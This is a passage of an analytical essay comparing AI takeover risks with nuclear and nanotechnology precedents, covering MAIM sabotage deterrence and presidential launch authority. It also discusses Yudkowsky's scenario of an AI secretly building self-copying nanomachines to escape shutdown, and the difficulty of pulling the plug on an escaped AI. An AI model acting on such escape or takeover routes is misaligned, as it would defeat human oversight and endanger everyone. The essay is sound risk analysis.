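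Others think a long enough lead would overcome this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first state with superintelligence could easily disarm everyone else. One supporter, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025), James Fearon objects that we cannot usefully define something we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, without being improbable.

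Delaney's doubts apply most strongly to the first months of a lead, before the factories exist. A leader would also have to avoid a rival's notice during those months, because thousands of interceptors are hard to hide, and discovering them would give a nuclear power a reason to strike before the interceptors were ready.

Political restraint might not bind an AI at all. Truman had to consider voters, Congress and allies, and he had moral objections of his own. A misaligned AI would have restraint only if its training had happened to produce some. If a person held the lead through an obedient AI, restraint would depend on that person. The American monopoly is also a single case, held by a democracy tired of war, and nobody knows what Stalin would have done with the same four years.

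### The Baruch Plan

Many people, including some who had built the bomb, came to believe that separate governments could not safely keep such a technology. In March 1946 a committee under Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs, while countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence.

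The committee thought ownership would work better than inspection. If any country could legally refine uranium, inspectors would have to prove that it intended to make a bomb. If only the authority could, a national refinery would be proof of a violation. The committee also wanted to spread the authority's plants across many countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would know that its rivals could do the same.

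Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen as his representative, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss inspection afterward. It also wanted the great powers to keep their veto.

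Each government asked the other to trust it first. The American plan would have sent foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs, and the authority would have answered to a United Nations in which America's friends had a majority. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to give up their weapons without knowing whether Stalin was building his own, which he was, with the help of spies inside the American project. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission supported Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council.

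The danger of nuclear weapons led governments to discuss a central authority, but they did not accept one. They relied instead on deterrence and, much later, on treaties that left each nuclear state in charge of its own weapons.

Rendall and colleagues note that some writers now want a similar international monopoly over advanced AI research, and that it would face many of the same obstacles. A new obstacle is that AI developers need fewer chips to reach a given ability as methods improve, whereas a bomb programme will always need uranium, and mines and enrichment plants are hard to hide. An AI authority might therefore begin by watching a few giant data centres and end up having to watch ordinary computers.

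### Huemer's case for tyranny

If anyone with a computer could make something capable of killing everyone, an authority would have to watch everyone. Michael Huemer, a libertarian philosopher, reluctantly reached this conclusion in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020). He observes that technology tends to let people do more at lower cost, and that anything powerful enough to do great good can also do great harm. If this trend continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy humanity cheaply. Even if only one person in a billion would want to, about eight such people would be alive today.

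Huemer considers three defences. Governments could restrict the most dangerous technologies, but there may be too many to identify in advance. They could build protection against each weapon, but attacking is usually cheaper than defending. Huemer cites the American defence secretary Robert McNamara, who told the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would build enough missiles to overwhelm it. The third option is to monitor everyone all the time, especially officials, so that others can step in when someone starts to destroy the world, though Huemer asks his readers for a better idea.

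Huemer's argument applies better to engineered viruses, or to AI models that people can download and run privately, than to nuclear weapons. No individual or terrorist group has ever built a nuclear weapon, because the material is rare and expensive to make. Restricting the material has been enough to keep the number of nuclear states at nine, without anyone monitoring the whole population. Huemer accepts that targeted restrictions have worked so far.

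One reader objected that states have been the most effective means of destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed but answered that this left open what to do about lone fanatics. The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued that a world government might be worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he quoted his own chapter from a book on global catastrophes, in which he warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government, which could then turn totalitarian. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

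Caplan called his 5 percent a guess and admitted that he had never lost sleep over it. Still, the figure is a problem for Huemer, who argues that even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction matters enormously because it threatens everyone who might live later. A tyranny lasting thousands of years would also ruin a vast number of future lives, so if universal monitoring made one even slightly more likely, Huemer would have to give that risk great weight too.

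Caplan's other argument is weaker. He points out that countries which "did nothing" about poverty often became rich, and takes this as a general lesson in favour of inaction. But a country can see the results of its poverty policy and change course, which would be impossible after human extinction.

The two men would probably agree that one test of a monitoring system is whether the people it watches can still dismiss those who run it. Until now, a state that wanted to watch everyone had to employ a large part of the population as watchers, and East Germany came close to doing so. If AI did the watching, those who controlled it would need very few helpers. Huemer's rule that officials must also live under surveillance would then work only if somebody outside the government could see the results and act on them.

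### One person's authority to launch

The atomic bomb concentrated the power to order its use in the US president. After Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission, and in 1948 a government policy paper confirmed that the decision belonged to the president. At first this was a restraint, because it kept the bomb away from generals who might have used it sooner.

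Missiles later made the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike more dangerous. A missile fired from Russia can reach the United States in about half an hour, which might leave the president only minutes to decide whether to fire back. Congress could not meet in that time, so the procedure does not include it. A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase of attack options. To order a strike, the president reads a code from a card to prove his identity, and officers at the Pentagon send the order to crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers. The president may consult advisers, but none of them has a veto, and the procedure is the same whether or not anyone has attacked.

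Huemer overstates the president's legal authority when he remarks that it allows a first strike at any time and for any reason. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, lawyers disagree about whether a president could lawfully start a nuclear war alone, and officers must refuse a clearly illegal order. But a court would have no time to stop such an order.

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor, called this arrangement a *thermonuclear monarchy* in her 2014 book of that name. She argues that the American Constitution made war difficult by requiring many people's consent. Congress had to debate and vote for it, and then much of the population had to be willing to fight. A nuclear strike requires neither. She even reads the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as a way of spreading military power across the population. Scarry calls nuclear weapons "out of ratio" because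 they let very few people kill very many, and she concludes that a country cannot keep them and remain a democracy.

By the definitions used here, Scarry is right that this is domination. People all over the world live under a power that could kill them on one person's order, whatever that person intends. But it is not rule, because a president cannot use a warhead to collect taxes or win an election, and loses the codes when a successor takes office. The United States has had these weapons for eight decades and has remained a democracy in most other respects, which is hard to reconcile with her conclusion.

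Even a nuclear strike needs people to carry it out. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could be sure that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him, but it still needed other officers to turn the keys, and any of them might have had the same doubt without mentioning it.

Short warning times moved the decision to use nuclear weapons from Congress to one person, and faster warfare could move it from that person to a machine. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would leave people less time to decide in a crisis. They cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions. But a president with three minutes to accept or reject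 a computer's advice would be in charge only formally, like the president who signs whatever his ministries' AI has drafted.

### How an AI differs from a bomb

Nuclear weapons have no goals. They can explode by accident, but they don't make plans or resist being dismantled. Governments could therefore treat nuclear danger as a matter of what other people might do, without worrying that their own weapons would choose to act against them.

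A bomb also can't govern the country it destroys. Drexler drew this contrast between nuclear weapons and nanomachines in the 1980s, and it applies equally to AI. The same system that helps to defeat a country could afterwards read its mail, pay its officials and run its courts. In 1949, the Americans could have burned Soviet cities but had no means of governing the survivors, which a lead in AI could provide.

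Knowledge alone was not enough to build a nuclear bomb. Soviet spies obtained detailed plans of the American bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to find uranium and build reactors. A stolen AI model needs only chips to run, so a lead based on software could disappear faster than the American nuclear monopoly did. However, Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even with the same models.

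Finally, AI has many civilian uses. Hospitals and banks do not depend on nuclear weapons, so a government can give up the weapons without making its citizens poorer. A data centre that trains a dangerous model may also serve thousands of businesses. This makes a ban harder to accept, and it makes an attack on the data centre look more like an attack on the country.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The most discussed attempt to apply nuclear strategy to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It proposes *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

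Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert damage, move to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states have reason to do this because a successful rival could dominate them, and an unsuccessful one could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Without a check like this, they fear officials would repeat the Cold War attitude of "better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

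MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Nuclear states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would strike before its rival had done any harm. In this respect it resembles the proposals of Russell and von Neumann, although its targets are machines instead of cities. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, acknowledge the difference and compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the threat is not aggressive, because a bid for total dominance already justifies self-defence.

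### Where the threat might fail

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but progress in AI is gradual and happens indoors. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask when China should act if the United States approaches superintelligence in small steps, none alarming by itself. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge number of AIs doing AI research without human involvement would be a clear enough line. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

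*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this line comes as late as possible, when very little time may be left to react. The line is also hard to detect. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign spy would probably know less. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but Abecassis points out that this is circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

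Sabotage might also delay a project without stopping it. Abecassis gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably reached only about 11 percent of those it could have affected. A developer whose training run fails can go back to the last saved version. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, and that states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

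Delaying a state's AI programme through sabotage may be worthwhile, but the threat of delay is a poor deterrent. Analysts at the RAND Corporation pointed out that a state loses the same thing whether it halts its programme or has it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. To deter more strongly, the saboteur would have to add further punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would increase the danger of a wider war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect a similar problem if projects become well protected against hackers, because only the threat of missiles would then remain.

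That threat may not be believable between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. They add that both might risk war if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Delaney estimated a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then sabotage American projects enough to delay them by six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that the whole scheme works. The numbers are one analyst's guesses, but they show that the scheme could fail even if each step is more likely than not to succeed.

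Abecassis would move the line to an earlier stage, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe. This brings the proposal closer to the Acheson–Lilienthal report, in which building a refinery was already a violation. It would also mean giving up or postponing some of AI's benefits, a sacrifice that governments in 1946 did not have to consider to the same extent.

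Other proposals rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends that rivals restrain and reassure each other and make themselves harder to harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws a similar lesson from the Cold War. It recommends that the United States protect its AI industry and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive a rival's breakthrough without attacking first. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. When the Americans discovered in 1949 that their nuclear monopoly had ended, they did not panic, partly because they could cope with the loss.

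### When the machine is the adversary

Most of this strategy assumes that whichever state builds superintelligence will control it. Amadori and colleagues identify that assumption as the main difference between those who expect one state to dominate the world and those who expect humanity to lose control. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence could itself end up at the top of the international order. Cold War strategists did not need to plan for this because nuclear weapons could not take power themselves.

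Deterrence might work to some extent on an AI that still depended on human power grids and chip factories, because it would have a great deal to lose in a nuclear war. Delaney notes that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could wreck electronics across a continent, including data centres, and set AI development back by years. But people would also lose their electricity, along with the hospitals and water supplies that need it. An AI could doubt, perhaps correctly, that any government would do this to its own citizens.

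Smaller measures are less certain to work. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that American officials had no quick, lawful way to cut the power to an escaped AI. Officials might not find the computers it was running on, and in two recent incidents backup generators kept data centres running after they lost grid power. The United States has worked for decades to ensure that a president can launch nuclear missiles within minutes, but it has no comparable procedure for switching off a data centre.

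## Nanotechnological weapons as a precedent

In the 1980s K. Eric Drexler thought that a state with molecular machines and advanced AI could conquer the world and then run it. Nobody has built the machines he described, so there is no history of their use to compare with the American nuclear monopoly. But people argued for decades about what the machines would do, and many arguments about AI takeover appeared early in that debate.

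### Assemblers

The central device in Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is the *assembler*, a proposed molecular machine that would build objects, including copies of itself, by placing molecules precisely. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random, whereas an assembler would hold a reactive molecule at the tip of a tiny arm and push it against the exact spot where it should bond. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's description of an assembler as a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long, conveyors that bring it molecules, and a tape whose bumps direct the arm's movements.

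Living cells already do something similar. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads a strand of RNA and links small molecules in the matching order. Drexler took cells as proof that molecular machinery can copy itself, and argued that engineers could make versions that worked with much tougher materials than protein.

He estimated that a self-copying machine with several arms, a tape reader and a simple computer would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but he used a more cautious figure of one billion. If the machine placed a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as fast as a bacterium does.

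Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 rounds of copying. Because every copy also builds copies, the population doubles each round and reaches 2^36, or about 69 billion machines. They would weigh only about a milligram in total, but after another eight hours or so, they would weigh a ton. A runaway population could therefore stay too small to notice for much of the time it took to become enormous.

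### Two threats in one chapter

Drexler devoted chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", to what could go wrong. He began with disasters that machines could cause without anyone intending them. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than a solar cell could crowd out real plants, he warned, and tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and reduce all life to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this the *gray goo* problem. The machines need not be gray or gooey, but the name reflects the idea that the winner of an evolutionary contest may be worthless. In the same part of the chapter, he warned that AI systems might gather enough knowledge and power to displace people.

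He then warned readers not to let this new threat make them overlook an older one, that states would use the machines for their own ends. Engineers could design weapons on computers before the first assembler worked, then build them in huge numbers within days of the breakthrough. The first state to make that breakthrough might quickly have a decisive military force.

Drexler wrote that a bomb can only blast things, but nanomachines and AI could also help a state to "govern a territory or a world". Hidden microphones and drugs are useful to even the most ruthless police in a way that nuclear weapons are not. Assemblers could make tiny listening devices by the billion, and AI that understood speech could monitor them all, so a state would no longer need half its population to spy on the other half. Machines designed to repair cells could sedate people or alter their brains.

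Drexler then argued that a state with these tools might not bother to control its population, because it could "simply discard people". Most people in most states work, prepare for work or raise future workers. Assemblers would do the physical labour, and AI could replace engineers, administrators and even leaders. Drexler thought the result would depend on whether the state existed to serve its people or to be served by them. A democracy that no longer needed taxpayers might leave its citizens freer. A totalitarian state had kept people alive because it needed their labour and killing them was expensive, and the new technology would remove both reasons. He concluded that an oppressive state must not be allowed to lead in the coming breakthroughs.

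The chapter's division between machines and states closely matches the division between an AI takeover and a human takeover. But Drexler's state does not fit neatly into the second category, because he thought that nobody fully controls a state, not even a king. If a state replaced its leaders along with everyone else, machines would be in charge even though no machine had rebelled. He did not explain why the last human leaders, who would have as much to lose as anyone, would agree to this. One possible answer is gradual disempowerment, in which leaders give up their decisions one at a time.

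The argument about discarding people also depends less on assemblers than it seems to, because it requires machines that can do people's work, and ordinary robots directed by AI would be enough. Carvalho reached much the same conclusion in 2025 without mentioning molecular machines.

### Energy, heat and sulfur

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*, nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) used physics to assess the gray goo scenario. He calculated that, without limits, a single machine that copied itself every 100 seconds could convert all the usable carbon in living things into machines in about two hours. He then examined what would slow the process.

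The machines would have to consume living things, which supply both carbon and fuel, because ordinary rock contains too little energy to power them. Drifting on the wind at ten metres per second, they would take about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, but only about 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites. Distance would therefore slow an accidental release much more than an attack launched from many sites.

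Shortages of particular elements could slow both. The designs Freitas examined contained 4 to 8 percent sulfur by weight, whereas the human body contains about 0.2 percent. Waiting to collect enough sulfur could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a designer might find a composition that needed less.

Heat sets a stricter limit. Building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 million joules, so the faster the machines worked, the more they would warm their surroundings. Freitas found that machines working slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would take about 20 months to consume all life. Even if they heated the surface to the boiling point of water, beyond which the living matter they consume would begin to boil, the last doubling alone would take about 12 days.

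Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough for people to respond. This conclusion depends on his assumption about waste heat. If the machines were a thousand times more efficient, the last doubling could take about a quarter of an hour, though he knew of no design that efficient. He also assumed that the defenders would have nanomachines of their own, and a 20-month warning would not help people who had no way to fight back.

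The calculation makes gray goo a less plausible accident, but it has little bearing on who might rule the world. A swarm that consumed everything would leave no one to rule, so it would be useful to a would-be ruler mainly as a threat, and carrying out the threat would also kill the person who made it.

### Falling an hour behind

The physicist Mark Gubrud took up Drexler's other concern, states' use of the machines, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper. He argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate but that self-copying factories would give an advantage to whoever struck first.

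Two states with a few thousand warheads each can tolerate some inequality, because a few hundred more would not let either disarm the other. Self-copying factories would make small delays matter much more. If the factories on both sides double every 15 minutes, a state that starts an hour late misses four doublings and has one-sixteenth as many factories as its rival. Growth would stop only when each side ran out of raw materials, perhaps within a day. The late starter would catch up about an hour after the leader reached that limit, so the leader would have only a short time to use its advantage.

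Gubrud argues that even equal forces would be unstable. Tiny weapons from both sides would fill the oceans and the space around the Earth, often very close to their targets. A state that ordered all its weapons to fire at the same instant could destroy many of the enemy's before they received a warning. Both sides would know this, so each might attack first for fear that the other would.

Despite this, Gubrud doubted that any country would ever gain a decisive lead. Nanotechnology research was spread across the world. Developing the technology a few years early would be expensive, and countries that followed would spend much less. States with nuclear weapons could build more of them and hide them better. He also thought democratic leaders would probably recoil from attacking a large country that had not provoked them. He accepted that a sufficient lead would let one state disarm all the others,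 and he expected fear of this to start an arms race even if no state ever did it.

These two parts of Gubrud's argument are in some tension. If a country could build a vast arsenal in a day, it might need a lead of only a week, and several countries could easily reach the breakthrough more than a week apart. A week's lead would help only a country that already had weapon designs ready and could keep the secret, so Gubrud's doubt is still reasonable. But it is weaker than it would be for a technology that took years to put into production.

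Gubrud also argued that AI alone could create the same dangers. He pointed out that people had limited the pace of the Cold War because they got tired, made mistakes and resisted being sent into senseless wars. A war machine that ran itself would not have these limits, and a fully automated industry could in effect copy itself, though more slowly than assemblers could.

If robot factories doubled only once a year, a country six months behind would face a disadvantage of about 1.4 to 1, and a one-hour delay would hardly matter. An AI arms race without assemblers would therefore put less pressure on governments to attack within hours, at least with weapons that factories have to build. Gubrud thought the most dangerous order of events would be for advanced AI to arrive first and then help design the assemblers, which now looks like the likely order if assemblers ever arrive.

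### Knowledge instead of uranium

Fear of nanotechnology reached a wide public in April 2000, when the magazine Wired published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Bill Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. The essay attracted much attention because Joy was the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and was not opposed to technology.

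Joy thought the new technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would need no rare materials, secret information or large plants. Small groups or individuals could use them with "knowledge alone", a danger he called *knowledge-enabled mass destruction*. Self-copying increased the danger, because one machine could become many, while a bomb explodes only once. He proposed *relinquishment*, or giving up research into the most dangerous technologies. He took hope from the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries.

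A passage about rule by machines had alarmed Joy. He came across it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and learned only on turning the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski thought people would drift into such dependence on machines that switching them off "would amount to suicide", without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. If people did keep control, he wrote, a tiny elite would hold it and no longer need anyone else. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but admitted seeing some merit in the reasoning. Neither of the two scenarios, gradual disempowerment and human takeover, requires nanotechnology.

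Joy's claim about knowledge has held up poorly for assemblers. He thought the breakthrough that would make them possible was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020. Detailed designs have been in print since 1992, but nobody has built an assembler from them. Knowledge would be enough only after someone had built the first general-purpose machine and others could get one. The claim fits AI better because finished models are easy to copy.

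*Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) credits Joy with introducing many watchdog groups to these dangers. One of those groups, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Freitas and Merkle objected that a ban would fail and mostly hold back the responsible researchers who might build defences. They quote Joy himself saying in 2003 that the technologies would not stop themselves, so people should "give the good guys a head start".

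### A shield that nobody could switch off

The defence most often proposed was an *active shield*, Drexler's term for a system of nanomachines that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous ones, as an immune system attacks germs. Joy thought such a shield would be extremely dangerous because it might attack the living world it was supposed to protect.

A shield could also become a kind of ruler. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann recommend a shield that no government would own. Many automatic watchers would monitor one another and everyone else, and would reveal information to people only when they detected an agreed sign of danger. Engineers would develop the system in the open, and countries would switch it on at the same time. Once running, it would hold "an effective monopoly of force" and take physical action against any watcher that malfunctioned.

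This arrangement is meant to prevent tyranny, and it would be hard for a dictator to capture. But it would also be a singleton, close to the self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom's definition allows. The shield would have unchecked control over people if they later decided its rules were wrong and could not change them, even if it only ever stopped weapons. Gubrud faced a similar difficulty. He thought only a single global security system could prevent a war between states with nanotechnology, and he hoped countries could build one by agreement without creating a world government that might become tyrannical.

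### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known opponent of assemblers was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 he wrote in Scientific American that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". He argued that a machine would have to hold several atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and that its fingers, which are also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky to release an atom that bonded to them.

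Drexler answered in an open letter published by the Foresight Institute, an organisation he had founded to prepare for nanotechnology. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes build complex molecules without such fingers, and wrote that he had always proposed to position reactive molecules, not to pick up single atoms. They continued the argument in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes work in water and so could not make materials such as steel or silicon. Drexler wrote in a June 2004 letter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemistry needs water.

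Drexler had the stronger arguments in this exchange. Chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in liquids other than water, and Freitas and Merkle add that Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems would be objections to placing atoms mechanically, not to self-replication. But the weakness of Smalley's arguments did not prove that an assembler would work. Nobody had built one, and Drexler's evidence consisted of calculations and computer models.

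The quarrel was also about money and reputation. As C&EN's *Drexler Smalley Debate* explains, Smalley feared that talk of nanotechnology's dangers would reduce public support for the field. He ended his side of the exchange by accusing Drexler and his circle of frightening children.

### What Drexler says he meant

In a twentieth-anniversary letter in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) blamed much of this on a misreading. He wrote that he had explained in 1986 that sensibly designed assemblers would need specially prepared materials and could not survive outside. He had then realised that tiny self-copying machines were unnecessary. A *nanofactory*, a box the size of a desktop appliance with rows of molecular machinery fixed inside, would be simpler and more efficient, and its parts would stop working if removed. But films and novels had already turned the idea into swarms of "nanobots"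 that ate the world. Researchers who made coatings and fine particles did not want to be associated with this, and the organisers of the American government's nanotechnology programme excluded molecular manufacturing from it.

His account is only partly fair to his readers. The nanobots of popular fiction were cruder than anything in his book. But the passage Joy quoted from chapter 11 says that gray goo "could stem from a simple laboratory accident", so people who feared an accident had not invented the idea.

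Later work moved the concern from accidents to deliberate misuse. A gray goo machine would have to travel, protect itself from sunlight and chemicals, carry its own blueprints, digest whatever it found and build copies, all in one tiny device. Freitas and Merkle conclude that nobody would make such a thing by mistake. They also quote a 2004 paper in which Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a fellow advocate of nanofactories, argue that ordinary weapons would be easier to make and more attractive to investors, so the real problem was military competition. Drexler had already raised that threat in his own chapter, but it had received far less attention than the goo.

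### Forty years without an assembler

In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed Drexler's technical proposals for molecular manufacturing at the request of Congress. According to a review by the funder Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific error in his calculations. But it did not think the calculations could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would eventually be, and it recommended funding experiments that could link his models to reality. Drexler welcomed this as the first competent judgment in 20 years, although the committee had left open whether he was right.

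Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, reporting that it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. In about 2015, Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus either way. The researchers it interviewed generally thought that some form of *atomically precise manufacturing*, the newer name for the idea, was possible in principle. But the physicist Philip Moriarty thought it would work with only a few materials, and another physicist, Richard Jones, doubted that Drexler's preferred route, using soft, protein-like machines to build hard ones, would work.

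Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) records that Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years, although he thought a well-organised project might build one in that time. As of 2026, no laboratory has built a nanofactory or a general-purpose assembler. Researchers can fold DNA into chosen shapes, design new proteins with AI, and move single atoms around a surface with a special microscope. These are real steps towards what Drexler described, but none has produced a device that can build a copy of itself, let alone a weapon.

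### Why Yudkowsky arms the AI with nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to defeat humanity and has often used nanotechnology to explain how. His 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* describes an AI that learns to predict how proteins fold, emails commercial laboratories to order custom molecules, and gets an unsuspecting person to mix them. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the result is a swarm of diamond-like "bacteria" that copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world, and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky presents this scenario as a minimum because he thinks a superintelligence would find a method at least as effective.

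Nanotechnology solves two problems for an AI in such a story. Molecular machines could run the power plants and build new chips, so the AI would no longer need human workers. The machines could also multiply in secret, so people would have no chance to switch the AI off or bomb its data centres.

Freitas's heat limit would be little protection here. Under his assumptions, a swarm that kept the Earth's average temperature below 27°C would start to reach the limit only at about 50 million tonnes. Even a milligram of machines for every person alive would weigh only about eight tonnes. He also thought that machines living on air and sunlight were possible in theory, though very difficult to make.

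Critics reply that intelligence cannot replace experiments. In a 2023 essay on Yudkowsky's diamond-like bacteria, the physicist who blogs as titotal argued that researchers had barely begun to build anything like them and that simulating the chemistry accurately takes enormous computing power. An AI would probably need years of laboratory work, during which people could notice it. Most of the experts Open Philanthropy interviewed also thought that advanced forms of the technology were a long way off. They considered it very unlikely that dangerous abilities would surprise someone following the field closely, unless a government developed them in secret.

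Yudkowsky's 2008 story required predicting a protein's shape, a problem that DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved in 2020. But AlphaFold learned from the shapes of many thousands of proteins that laboratories had measured over decades, and no such collection exists for diamond-like machines. Predicting the shape of a natural protein is also much easier than designing a self-copying machine that works the first time. A superintelligence would surely need fewer experiments than people do, but nobody knows how many fewer, and the secrecy of Yudkowsky's scenario depends on that number.

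The argument that AI could take over does not depend on nanotechnology, but the takeover would look different without it. The gradual handover of work and the manipulation of a dictator require no new weapon, and a very large number of AIs might manage without one. Peterson and her co-authors point out that biotechnology is already a limited form of molecular machinery, so part of the danger does not depend on assemblers.

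Without nanotechnology, an AI could not become independent of people overnight. It would have to build up its own industry over years, mostly where people could see it. This weakens the prediction that everyone would die suddenly more than it weakens the prediction that people would lose control. It also gives people more time to resist, if they recognise what is happening.

### What an unbuilt weapon can show about AI

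Unlike the nuclear monopoly, assemblers have left no record of what people did with them, so they cannot show how a government with a decisive lead would behave. They can only help test arguments, as when Freitas examined the fear that self-replicating machines would consume the biosphere and calculated how much heat they would release.

Sceptics can fairly use this history as a warning about forecasts, because intelligent people argued in detail that assemblers were coming, and the dates they expected passed. But some of the same people made forecasts about AI. In the essay where he expected assemblers within 20 years, Joy also thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, although he had never felt that any software he worked on came close to thinking. In his 2006 letter, Drexler wrote that great advances in machine intelligence were still waiting for new ideas. Assemblers still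 exist only as drawings, but the new ideas for AI arrived, and AI agents can now write large programs and break into other companies' computers.

One likely reason for the difference is that AI is useful before it is finished. Companies can sell a model that makes mistakes, spend the money on a better one, and test each version. A partly built assembler has no commercial use. The failure of nanotechnology to arrive on time is therefore weak evidence that AI progress will stall. It is better evidence against scenarios in which an AI must secretly invent a whole new industry like nanotechnology, because several decades of human effort, even if small, have failed to produce it.

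The dispute also shows how a vivid disaster can distract from a more ordinary one. Smalley and Drexler argued over whether nanobots were chemically possible, while few people discussed what a state would do with automated arsenals and no need for workers. The debate about AI could be distracted in the same way if people treat Yudkowsky's diamond-like bacteria as the main argument that AI could take over. Even if such bacteria are impossible, a government could still replace its soldiers and officials with AI.

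## How long such rule could last

A dictator who replaced his soldiers and officials with AI would remove the people who have most often overthrown dictators, but he would still grow old and die. Musk, warning of an "immortal dictator", treated this mortality as the main difference between a human tyrant and a machine. How much it matters depends on what ended past tyrannies and on whether a human ruler could make his rule outlast him.

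### Why the worst regimes ended

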